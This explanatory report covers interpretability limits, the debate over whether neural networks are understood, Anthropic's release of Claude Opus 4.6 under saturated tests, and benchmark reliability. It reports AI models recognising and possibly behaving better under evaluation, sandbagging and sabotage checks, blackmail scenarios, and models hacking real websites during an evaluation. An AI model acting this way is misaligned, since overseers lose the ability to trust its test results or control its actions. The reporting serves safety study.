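In the other reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but regrets that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to those companies' unpublished designs. The reply also returns to one of the field's original aims, anticipating harmful behaviour that nobody has yet seen. A description that predicts a neuron's response to ordinary text may not help with that. A 2.9% rise in average loss could also hide a large change on a few rare prompts.

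### Amodei's goal for 2027

In April 2025, a month after the two papers on Haiku, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *The Urgency of Interpretability*. *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, an introduction to the Haiku research, quotes his admission in the essay that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Amodei also wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

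As of December 2026, researchers have made real progress but are not close to tracing everything a model computes. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced a technique that picks out concepts a model is ready to put into words, and used it to uncover reasoning that did not appear in the model's output (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). Shone and Dunlap used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had given to models (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026). They also tested methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Testing only the model's answers could easily have missed this.

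But the same study found that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as Google DeepMind had found with sparse autoencoders. The neurons' advantage was that they needed no labels. If "by 2027" includes all of that year, Anthropic has about twelve months left. It would also need to show what share of a model's problems its tools can find, and no one has a trustworthy figure for that.

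### Why a clean inspection proves little

Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a particular mechanism operates in a particular context, but safety often requires showing that a harmful mechanism does not operate in any context. They warn of a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss a computation that matters for safety, and say that in a safety case, a failure to find problems would justify only a very modest change of opinion. This matters in practice because Anthropic already considers evidence from inside its models when it decides on releases.

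Some invented numbers show why the change would be so modest. Suppose that auditors see a 10% chance that a model contains a certain harmful mechanism, and that their method would find it a quarter of the time if it were there. They look and find nothing. The chance that the mechanism is there is now

(0.1 × 0.75) / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 0.077

or 7.7%, which is hardly lower than before. With a method that found the mechanism 99% of the time, the chance would fall to about 0.1%. Auditors can estimate the real detection rate by planting faults in models on purpose and then looking for them. However, a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training.

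An attribution graph also covers only one prompt, so it can miss a harmful behaviour whose trigger nobody has tried. A complete catalogue of a model's neurons would help because it would not depend on choosing the right prompt, but a harmful behaviour need not have a neuron of its own. Shone and Dunlap found that further training reuses functions that a model's neurons already had. A model that writes password-stealing software probably relies on many of the same neurons as one that helps an office worker reset a login, so auditors could find a harmless description for every neuron and still not rule out that the model can write malware.

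## The dispute over whether neural networks are already understood

Some scientists, investors and AI researchers reject the claim that nobody understands neural networks well. Their reasons differ, and some of these critics could accept everything Anthropic's researchers found inside Claude and still reject the claim.

### The case that engineers already understand networks

The most developed argument comes from Radboud University in the Netherlands. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) object to applying "mysterianism", the idea that people cannot understand the human mind, to machines. Whether or not the idea is right about minds, engineers built neural networks, and the preprint calls it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to claim that nobody knows how the networks work.

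Engineers know a network's structure because they designed it. They also know its purpose and the mathematical function they trained it to approximate. For a language model, that function takes text and gives the next token.

On this view, a network's size makes no difference, because a network consists of many simple units. Each does much the same calculation as logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a measurement *x*:

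*p*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*x* − μ)/*s*))

Here μ is the value at which the outcome has a 50% chance, and *s* sets how gradually the probability changes. If students who study for 10 hours have a 50% chance of passing an exam, and *s* is 2 hours, then a student who studies for 12 hours has a 73% chance. Statisticians understand this formula well. Alon Zakai, who has a background in neuroscience and computer science, published a reply to the preprint in June 2026. He quotes a passage in which Guest and colleagues ask what difference it makes to have hundreds or thousands of units instead of one.

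Guest and colleagues do concede one gap in people's knowledge, the data. In another passage that Zakai quotes, they say a network only houses data, as a database does. When a library digitises its documents and adds a search tool, the interesting thing to understand is still the content of the documents. They think the amount of data is also what changed over the years, from nine thousand data points in 1988 to 14 million in the image collection ImageNet in 2018 and essentially everything people had put on the internet by 2025.

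Language models keep surprising the people who make them, but this doesn't by itself show that the models aren't understood. Much simpler systems are also hard to predict. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, moves so chaotically that a physicist who knows its equations can't say where it will be a few minutes later, yet we still say that physicists understand it.

Guest and colleagues also believe that nobody could find thoughts or feelings by examining a mechanism, whether a brain or a computer. As Zakai reads them, a researcher who looks for thoughts in a network and sees only arithmetic has not found a gap in what people know about networks. The preprint adds that "understanding" has no technical meaning in these discussions, and that this vagueness helps companies sell AI.

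### Marr's three levels and the chess engine

Zakai accepts much of this but thinks it leaves out a level of explanation. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which someone can explain a system that processes information. Zakai illustrates them with an old-fashioned chess engine, in which people wrote every rule.

| Level | Question | Chess engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
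| Task | What is it trying to do? | Pick a winning move | Predict text and give answers that people prefer |
| Algorithm | By what procedure? | Look up stored positions, or search a few moves ahead | Mostly unknown |
| Implementation | What carries it out? | Code on a processor | Arithmetic on parameters that the developer can read |

Suppose you have bet money on beating the engine. You know that it plays chess, and you can read every instruction it runs, but you still don't know how to win. If you learned that it searches only three moves ahead, you could set a trap that takes four. If you learned that it relies on stored positions instead, you could play unusual moves until it reached a position it had never stored.

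The programmer of an ordinary chess engine chooses the procedure it follows, whereas the developers of a neural network for chess choose its design and train it on good moves without specifying whether it should memorise or search, or how far ahead it should look. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the same point about neural networks in general.

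A toy example shows that the algorithm can vary while everything Guest and colleagues list stays the same. In it, a network with two inner units and an output unit receives two numbers and must answer 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise.

Training might produce a network that counts. One inner unit switches on when the inputs add up to more than 0.5, the other when they add up to more than 1.5, and the output is 1 when only the first unit is on. Training might instead produce a network that compares. One inner unit switches on when the first input exceeds the second by more than 0.5, the other when the second exceeds the first by more than 0.5, and the output is 1 when either unit is on.

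| Inputs | Counting network | Comparing network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first four rows are the training data, and both networks get all of them right. The networks have the same design and task, and everybody understands the kind of unit they use, but they give different outputs for 2 and 0, which was not in the training data. Each network has only nine parameters, so anyone can work out why in a minute or two. Interpretability research aims to do the same for models with billions of parameters, but that work is unfinished.

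The example also counts against the idea that only the data remain unknown, since both networks fit the same data. Among real networks, Zakai notes, larger ones trained on the same chess games often play better. Even if a network is a compressed copy of its data, there are many ways to compress data, and each is an algorithm. The comparison with a library fails here too, because programmers wrote the library's search tool, but nobody wrote the procedure a network uses to retrieve and combine what it has stored.

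### Where the two sides differ about words and where about facts

Much of the dispute concerns the word "understand". Guest and colleagues count a system as understood when experts grasp its design, purpose and mathematics. Zakai does not call this definition wrong, but points out that scientists often want more. Physicists knew how individual particles move before they developed statistical mechanics, which explains how large collections of particles behave, and few would deny that this improved their understanding.

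"Mechanism" is similarly ambiguous. Guest and colleagues use it for the structure that engineers specified, while interpretability researchers use it for the chain of causes behind a particular behaviour. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Re-description Fallacy" for the belief that calling a model "next-token prediction" or "matrix multiplication" settles questions about those causes. To find the causes in a neural network, as in a brain, researchers have to change one part at a time and see what happens, whereas they can open a mechanical clock and watch it work.

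The double pendulum shows that people can understand a system without being able to predict its behavior, but it differs from a language model in a way that matters for safety. A physicist who cannot predict where the pendulum will be can still use the conservation of energy to calculate a height it will never exceed. Nobody has a comparable law that limits what a language model will write.

One can accept a dismissive description of language models and still think that we don't understand them. Gyges agrees that a language model is "glorified autocomplete" and a bundle of statistics about words, but compares this to knowing that rivers are just water, from which we learn almost nothing about any given river.

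The two sides disagree about one matter of fact. Guest and colleagues write, in a sentence Zakai quotes, that networks "can only but provide correlations". Zakai objects that a single unit is limited in what it can compute, but a network with enough units can approximate any reasonably well-behaved function as closely as you like. A network that runs in a loop, as models do when they write out a chain of thought, can in principle carry out any algorithm that a computer can.

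These theorems show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. Zakai admits this, and also that language models might do little more than statistics on a vast amount of data. Some evidence points against that hypothesis, though. Researchers have found that networks trained on chess represent the board internally, and that some compute things chess players would recognise, such as the value of the pieces or whether an opponent can capture the queen.

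Claude's method for 36 + 59 seems to partly support both sides. Its memorised entry for the last digits looks like stored data, as Guest and colleagues would expect, but it's hard to describe how Claude used that entry without mentioning a procedure.

### Andreessen Horowitz's claim that the problem had been solved

Guest and colleagues think there was never much of a mystery about how neural networks work. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in 2023, and later the British Parliament, that there had been a mystery and that researchers had solved it. The firm said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", referring to the lack of transparency in the logic behind a model's conclusions. It presented this as a reason to trust open-source models.

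*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, quotes the statement and notes that the firm did not say which advancements it meant. It also says that researchers at the top AI companies who try to understand these models flatly rejected the claim. The website accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superhuman AI and so have reason to highlight the firm's mistake. But the researchers' view is clear from their own statements. Leo Gao of OpenAI has written that "we don't understand how neural networks work", and Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, strongly agreed.

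The firm's claim was wrong when it was made and would still be wrong today, although outsiders can study a model once a company publishes its parameters. Interpretability research was also making progress in 2023. *Towards Monosemanticity*, the best-known result of that autumn, found thousands of readable features in a language model, but the model was tiny and had only one layer. Two years later, even with better tools, Anthropic's researchers still could not explain how Claude handled most of the prompts they tried.

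### Are neural networks "white boxes"?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a more careful argument in their essay *AI is easy to control*, also from 2023. They call neural networks white boxes because developers can read and change every number inside them at almost no cost. Parents cannot do this with a child's brain, yet most children turn out reasonably well. Developers can also run a network repeatedly in any situation they can simulate, and calculate how to adjust every parameter so that the network does more of what they reward. Belrose and Pope argue that since people can shape each other's values without these advantages, shaping an AI's values should be easier.

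This argument is about control, so it does not depend on anyone being able to explain what the numbers mean. It also describes a real advantage, since Anthropic's researchers swapped one idea for another in Claude, in this case Texas and California, and no neuroscientist can do that in a person's head.

Developers can only correct a fault that shows up in some measurement. In the toy example, the counting network and the comparing network both make no errors in training. A developer with full access to every parameter would have no reason to prefer one based on their training results, and might not learn that they differ until someone entered 2 and 0. OpenAI had complete access to GPT-4o and still released a version that was far too sycophantic. Being able to change any parameter helps only once developers know which behaviour to look for or which parameters matter.

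A 2023 post on the website of Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, also calls deep learning a white box, but for a different reason. It argues that we know exactly how deep learning works, and that the results look mysterious because we cannot fit them into familiar concepts. This may well explain the feeling of mystery, but if people have no concepts for what a network is doing, that is one way of not understanding it. It is also unclear how bad the mismatch is, since the chess networks turned out to use some familiar concepts, and Cammarata now thinks that most neurons in language models have a recognisable function.

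Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "black box", which can mean that nobody can look inside or that nobody has made sense of what is there. In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry (2026) describes a university event where a physicist told the audience that AIs are black boxes that no one fully understands. Henry, who was there to argue that AI is not a black box, agreed that no one fully understands it. Anyone who has a model's parameters can look inside it, but a customer who only sends text to a company's model and gets text back cannot.

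Henry compares language models to *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Biologists have had its complete wiring diagram since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does. The comparison slightly favors those who say neural networks are not yet understood, because the diagram shows which neurons connect but not how strongly, whereas a developer has every number in the model. Still, it shows that a map of even a very small nervous system can fall far short of explaining it.

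### Which versions of "we do not understand AI" survive

Philosophers discuss these questions under the heading of opacity. Beisbart (2026) writes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that even computer scientists struggle to explain why some AI models do so well on new data. Beisbart separates the question of what opacity is from questions about its sources, whether it matters, and how far it can be reduced. The sources are in dispute. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) asks which of five common properties of these networks are enough to produce each of two kinds of opacity.

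The philosophers Boge and Paul Grünke draw the most useful distinction here, extending earlier work by Paul Humphreys. They call a process opaque if someone does not know all the elements relevant to knowledge of it, essentially opaque if that person cannot know them all, and fundamentally opaque if no one can.

Large language models are opaque today. They are probably also essentially opaque to a person working without a computer, who could not keep track of billions of numbers. But nobody has shown that they are fundamentally opaque, and anyone who says that people will never understand them can be accused of mysterianism. Gyges warns that if training made a network as efficient as possible, there might be no explanation of its behaviour shorter than the network itself. This is a prediction about future systems, and the readable neurons that researchers reported in 2026 offer some hope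 that it is too pessimistic.

Much of the dispute between Guest and Zakai is about what "relevant" means in these definitions. Engineers know the design, the training procedure and the data, which is what someone needs to build another network of the same kind. But ruling out a dangerous behaviour requires knowing what the finished network will do with inputs that nobody has tried, and for that the algorithm matters.

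It can be reasonable to rely on an opaque system. Beisbart's example is AlphaFold 2, an AI model that has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Comparisons with data suggest that a high fraction of these predictions are highly accurate, so it seems fair to trust the next one. This reasoning works because biologists can check many predictions of the same kind against experiments. A chatbot's good record on homework questions is much weaker evidence of how it will respond to someone planning an attack.

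Researchers know what neural networks are made of and what they are trained to do, and Guest and colleagues are right to complain when people talk as if nobody did. Anyone who has a network's parameters can look inside it. Nobody can predict everything a model will do, but the same is true of a double pendulum, so that alone proves little about whether models are understood.

None of the objections refutes the narrower claim that nobody can say what procedure a large model follows for most of what it does. Even Guest and colleagues do not provide such a procedure; they deny that understanding the model requires one. This gap also does not support the idea that models might be conscious. Zakai thinks that inference is unsound and suggests that the preprint is most useful for showing why.

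## The release of Claude Opus 4.6 with most automated tests saturated

In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, after judging that it could not do the whole job of a junior AI researcher. The company had built automated tests to settle that question, but the model scored too high on most of them for the results to settle it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the model, describes what the company relied on instead.

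### What Anthropic had to rule out

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's safeguards to its models' abilities. Under the version that applied to this release, a model crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4 if it could do the whole job of a remote junior researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic worried that models with this ability could speed up AI progress so much that the company's methods for assessing risk could not keep up. It also treated the ability as an early warning of other risks from highly autonomous models.

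A model that could do most of a junior researcher's short tasks would still not meet the threshold, because a researcher also has to keep a vaguely defined project going for weeks.

Anthropic could still have released Opus 4.6 if the model had crossed the threshold. It would have needed a certain level of security against theft of the model's parameters, which Opus 4.6 already had. It would also have needed a written case identifying the main risks from a model pursuing goals its developers never intended, and explaining how the company had reduced those risks to an acceptable level.

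Three teams tested the model for specific abilities and summarised their findings in a report, which a fourth team criticised. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision.

### How the tests ran out

Anthropic designed most of its tests of research ability to rule the threshold out, so a pass left the question open. These were the main results, with the model's best score where it made several attempts:

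| Task | Threshold | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code | 100 times faster | 427 times |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Get a weaker model to do better at a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Train a controller for a four-legged robot | 12 | 21.99 |
| Forecast a time series (hard version) | error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of complex tests | 65.83% |
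| Small research projects modelled on Anthropic's own | 0.6 | 0.61 |

The model still fell short on the forecasting and compiler tasks, but Anthropic concluded that most of the tests no longer gave useful evidence against the threshold and said it would probably stop using them. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had already scored slightly above 0.6 on the research projects.

Each task had a clear way to score the result, and most would take an expert between a few hours and a working week. Nobody had a comparable test for messier, longer work, so these results do not show that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher.

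The first result in the table also depended heavily on the scaffolding used. The model made the code 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard scaffolding and 427 times faster with an experimental version. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. It took the difference between the two scaffolding results as a sign that the available tools, and not only the model's own limits, might be holding it back.

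Another test used 45 difficult software problems to check for an easier milestone, the ability to do programming tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 problems, just short of the 22.5 needed to pass, even though it passed most of the tests for the harder milestone. This suggests that neither set of scores tracks research ability very closely.

Opus 4.6 also solved nearly every problem in Cybench, a set of computer security challenges, and Anthropic wrote that it could no longer use its current security benchmarks to track progress. Anthropic's policy set no formal threshold for computer security skills.

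### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. It asked them whether the model, with three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools, was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher in their area.

Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the other five because several seemed to have contradicted themselves. Some, for instance, had also said that the model probably could not handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It gave the final result as none out of 16.

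Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Claude. This time Anthropic also included people in general research and maintenance roles, since heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged that people who have hardly used a model can't judge it well.

Respondents thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job and sometimes finished a week's work in under a day with some help. But they thought it lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of large codebases. The median respondent thought it had doubled their productivity, though estimates of the increase ranged from 30% to 700%.

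Anthropic also looked at how its staff used the model and found that it had failed a significant number of real research tasks that would have been straightforward for a junior researcher. This is arguably better evidence than the survey because it concerns failures at the actual job, but Anthropic gave no figures.

### Why Anthropic released the model

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but called the argument for this "more tenuous than for any previous model". It said it was in a "gray zone" and expected that near-future models would probably cross it.

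Anthropic made similar statements about biological weapons, though it had better evidence for them from a trial in which experts used the model to write a laboratory protocol. The protocols contained 6.6 critical errors on average, and the company would have been concerned if the average had been below 1.8. It still admitted substantial uncertainty, partly because it knew little about who might attempt such an attack and what they would need from a model.

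Under time pressure, Anthropic's staff had also used Opus 4.6 to repair the software that ran its own tests and to analyse the results. A model with hidden aims could in principle use such work to tamper with its evaluation. The company did not think this had been a significant risk, partly because it had found no evidence of such aims. That reasoning is a little circular, since some of the evidence about the model's aims came from the evaluation.

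To compensate for the uncertainty, Anthropic wrote the Sabotage Risk Report that its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. It published the report on 10 February, shortly after the launch, with some passages removed. METR (2026), an independent organisation that measures what AI models can do, reviewed the report with access to the full text.

In its later, broader *Risk Report* (2026) for February, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low". It also judged that the benefits of its work as a whole outweighed the drawbacks for society, because staying in business as a leading developer let it do various beneficial things.

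The Risk Report sounds more confident than the system card partly because it addresses a different question. In it, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate all the work needed for research in a key field. A model could be far from that and still be close to replacing a junior employee.

### What METR accepted and what it found weak

METR also reviewed the part of the Risk Report about automated research. METR began the review on 6 March and published its findings on 8 May, about three months after Opus 4.6 was released to the public.

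The reviewers read the public documents and had their own measurements of the length of tasks the model could complete. Anthropic also gave them an internal review of the Risk Report, the survey questions, some results from its monitoring of research speed, and examples of mistakes the model had made. The reviewers saw summaries of the follow-up conversations with the five employees, but not the conversations themselves.

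METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but not that Anthropic had shown it. The reviewers would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if they had relied only on the evidence in the Risk Report. METR's own tests persuaded them, along with months of public use that had produced no credible reports of the model automating a field of research. The evidence from public use did not exist when the model was released.

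METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) details the criticisms. The reviewers rated several problems as significant, but none serious enough to overturn the conclusion.

One problem was that the most sceptical answer available in the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, which is far from "very low", they would all have ticked that box and Anthropic would have reported the same unanimous result. METR also doubted that people can judge such things well, because it had struggled to get accurate estimates of how AI affected software developers' work in its earlier experiments with them.

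Anthropic also assumed that research is safe as long as AI cannot do all of it. But progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems took over the programming, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction. Another of Anthropic's assumptions was that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, which METR thought was likely but wanted to see an argument for.

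METR considered the survey's wording a lesser problem. The survey's title referred to the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic had also followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, which could have nudged them towards answers implying a lower one, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure.

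The reviewers also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one of the five employees as a no, when this person had never directly answered the key question, even after the follow-up. The accurate result was fifteen answers below 50% and one missing. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and left the point out of an updated version of its review.

Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review or veto its publication. It did neither, but METR wants future agreements to exclude the veto. The review's conclusion covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release.

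### Whether it was reasonable to release on judgement

Anthropic's defenders can point out that no available test could have answered the question. The company already relied on expert opinion to assess other dangers, such as biological weapons. It also argued that measuring a model's effect on real research could be more accurate than testing it on any fixed set of tasks. An employee who has worked with a model for weeks may notice weaknesses that no benchmark covers.

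Even if the 16 employees had been wrong, the policy would have required little more of Anthropic, because the company wrote the extra document anyway and already had the required security in place.

Anthropic did not specify in advance what result would count as crossing the threshold. It said only that it would expect many positive answers across most parts of the company. Five of the 16 people initially answered positively, and the reported number fell to zero after private conversations. All 16 worked for Anthropic, which earns money by releasing models.

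The good outcome does not show that the survey was a sound test, because a poor method will often give the right answer when the danger is small. The survey would probably have produced the same reassuring result for a model somewhat closer to the threshold. The release still seems defensible, mainly because Anthropic took precautions in case it was wrong. That defence weakens with each new model, as the distance to the threshold shrinks and safety depends more on the safeguards.

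### What 10,000 clean runs can show

Even a test that is not saturated gives only partial assurance. Suppose a developer runs a model 10,000 times on independent tasks and sees no failures. The rule used earlier for one-in-a-million failures, *n* ≈ 3 / *p*, then gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

*p* ≈ 3 / 10,000

If the rate really were that high and people used the model 100 million times, that would mean

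100,000,000 × 3 / 10,000 = 30,000 failures

The true number could also be zero, and the test cannot distinguish between the two.

Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to rerun 9,000 random requests that its employees had made to Claude Code, its programming tool, and found no sabotage. The rate of detectable sabotage on such requests is therefore probably below 1 in 3,000. Another Claude model and then human reviewers also checked 1,000 random records of dangerous-capability tests for deliberate underperformance. They found no explicit cases, so the upper bound on their rate is about 3 in 1,000. Anthropic warned that this check could easily have missed subtle underperformance that the model never put into words.

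These bounds hold only for tasks like the ones in the sample. The 9,000 requests came from the real work of one company's staff. That makes them better than invented scenarios, but they show little about what the model would do for a criminal, or for a government ministry that gave it control of a computer network.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can make test results an unreliable predictor of how a model behaves in real use, even when the tasks look the same. If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, a lack of bad behaviour in testing shows only how it behaves when it believes someone is checking.

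Because of this worry, Anthropic did not get one of the outside assessments it had sought. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and similar behaviour, received an early version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another two days later. Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model's output so often described the situation as a test that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment and asked readers not to count its work as evidence either way.

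Counting such remarks is an unreliable way to measure awareness, though. Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tested an early version, found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for Opus 4.5. But when the testers showed it a single conversation and asked about it, Opus 4.6 recognised a test 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

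This could raise the upper bound calculated above. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model recognised 45.5% of 10,000 tests as tests and always behaved well in those. Only the other 5,450 would be evidence of its normal behaviour, so the bound would rise to about 5.5 in 10,000, or 55,000 failures in 100 million uses. If the model recognised every test, the clean record would give no bound.

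Anthropic tried to measure the effect by altering the model's internal activity. Researchers recorded this activity for pairs of prompts, one stating that the model was in a test and the other that it was in an ordinary conversation. The difference between the recordings gave them a rough signature of "this is a test". They then weakened the signature while the model went through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. As a control, they did the same with signatures from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about it leaving.

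Weakening one of the four test-related signatures moderately increased bad behaviour, mostly by making the model more willing to go along with misuse or harmful instructions. The other three, and the controls, had much smaller effects. Even then, Opus 4.6 misbehaved less than an unaltered Claude Sonnet 4.5. In separate scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or sabotage research, the rate of misbehaviour stayed near zero.

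Anthropic offered two explanations for the increase. The model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested, in which case it would be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Or considering whether a request is a test may be part of how it detects suspicious requests, which it would also do with real users. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, since another tool that reads the model's internal activity still detected frequent signs of it in the blackmail scenario.

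### From thresholds to overall judgements

The February Risk Report was the first under a new version of Anthropic's policy. Under the older version, Anthropic checked whether a given model had crossed a threshold and decided in advance what it would do if one had. Now it publishes a report every three to six months on all its models, including those it uses only internally. It considers the models' abilities together with its safeguards, rates each risk, and weighs the total against the benefits of its work.

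This is a sensible response to tests that can no longer show which side of a threshold a model is on, and it brings security and monitoring into the assessment. But it also makes it harder for outsiders to say that Anthropic has broken a rule. As thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, there seems to be no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium".

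By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for automated research from "very low" to "low", according to a news story carried by Webull, a trading platform. Claude was writing most of the company's new code, and research was significantly faster as a result, though Anthropic did not think it was twice as fast. The policy now set its threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

Anthropic was also less confident. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that "our most concrete task-based evaluations" no longer captured increases in ability. Anthropic had given much the same reason for its difficulties in February.

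Anthropic had a new test, CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's staff had already solved. Model 2, an internal model that the company did not plan to release, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

thezvi praises Anthropic for disclosing so much, but objects that it keeps rewording its thresholds. If a model crossed a line in a way that seemed harmless, thezvi would expect the company to move the line. On the other hand, thezvi would also expect Anthropic to act on an obviously dangerous model that had technically crossed no line, and thinks its release decisions so far have been good ones.

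After serious security failures at OpenAI, Anthropic searched its old test records and found three incidents in which its models had hacked real websites during an evaluation that gave them unintended internet access. The search missed some records. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found these and identified a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore had a record of this incident when it released the model, but took about seven months to notice it.

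### Levels of assurance from outside audits

METR's review and Apollo's preliminary testing both came from outside Anthropic but gave very different amounts of assurance. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for comparing such checks. At the lowest level, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. At the highest, they verify a company's claims continuously, with enough access to catch the company if it tries to deceive them.

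METR's review of the Risk Report was probably nearer the bottom of that scale. The reviewers depended on Anthropic for most of the internal evidence, and Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing. A more demanding audit might have let them read the follow-up conversations, interview the 16 employees and rerun the saturated tests with better scaffolding.

Giving auditors more access would expose trade secrets that they would need to protect, and a thorough audit takes time that a company rushing to release a model may not want to give. An audit checks a developer's claims against existing evidence. It could have established exactly what the 16 employees believed about Opus 4.6, but finding out whether they were right would still have required a new test.

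## Whether tests overstate or understate what AI can do

Even a better test than Anthropic's staff survey might have given the wrong answer about Claude Opus 4.6. A test overstates a model's ability when the model scores well but does worse at the real work the test is meant to represent. It understates that ability when the model scores badly at something it could have done. Both errors are common, so the fact that AI tests are unreliable is not by itself a reason to think AI is either weaker or stronger than its scores suggest.

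### Leaked answers and multiple-choice shortcuts

Benchmark questions often end up in training data, and memorised answers can raise a score a lot. For example, if a model can solve 60% of new questions but has memorised the answers to 30 of the 100 questions in a test, it will score about 72, getting those 30 right plus about 42 of the other 70.

Multiple-choice questions add another error. A model that knows 60 answers out of 100 and guesses the rest from four options will score about 70. Testers can correct for blind guessing because they know the odds. But if careless wording lets the model rule out two wrong options on each question it doesn't know, half its guesses will succeed and its score will rise to about 80. Testers can't correct for that shortcut unless they notice it.

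MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, offers up to ten options, so blind guessing would raise the same model's score only to 64. But *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) points out that MMLU-Pro also has different questions that demand more reasoning. The drop in score from MMLU to MMLU-Pro therefore doesn't show how much a model was guessing.

Mistakes in a test's questions can move a score either way. For example, a model that answers correctly loses a point when the answer key is wrong. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, grades the quality of benchmarks. In October 2026 it verified one benchmark, called three flawed and lacked the information to judge four, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

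### Experienced developers who were slower with AI

Even a flawless test can mislead if its tasks are cleaner than real work. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers, as quickly as they could. Those who had GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant, took 56% less time. But the exercise was self-contained and had automatic checks, and Copilot's training data probably included many such servers.

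The METR trial *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary work instead. Its 16 participants were developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to write. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code.

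The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI. This order matters because some earlier studies counted lines of code or finished tasks, and AI can raise those counts by making code wordier or encouraging people to split up their work. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

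The researchers measured the effect as

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

and estimated *S* at 0.19, after adjusting for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. A task that took 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown could have been trivial or large. Nobody had predicted it:

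| Estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers, after the study | −20% |
| Economists | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Measured result | +19% |

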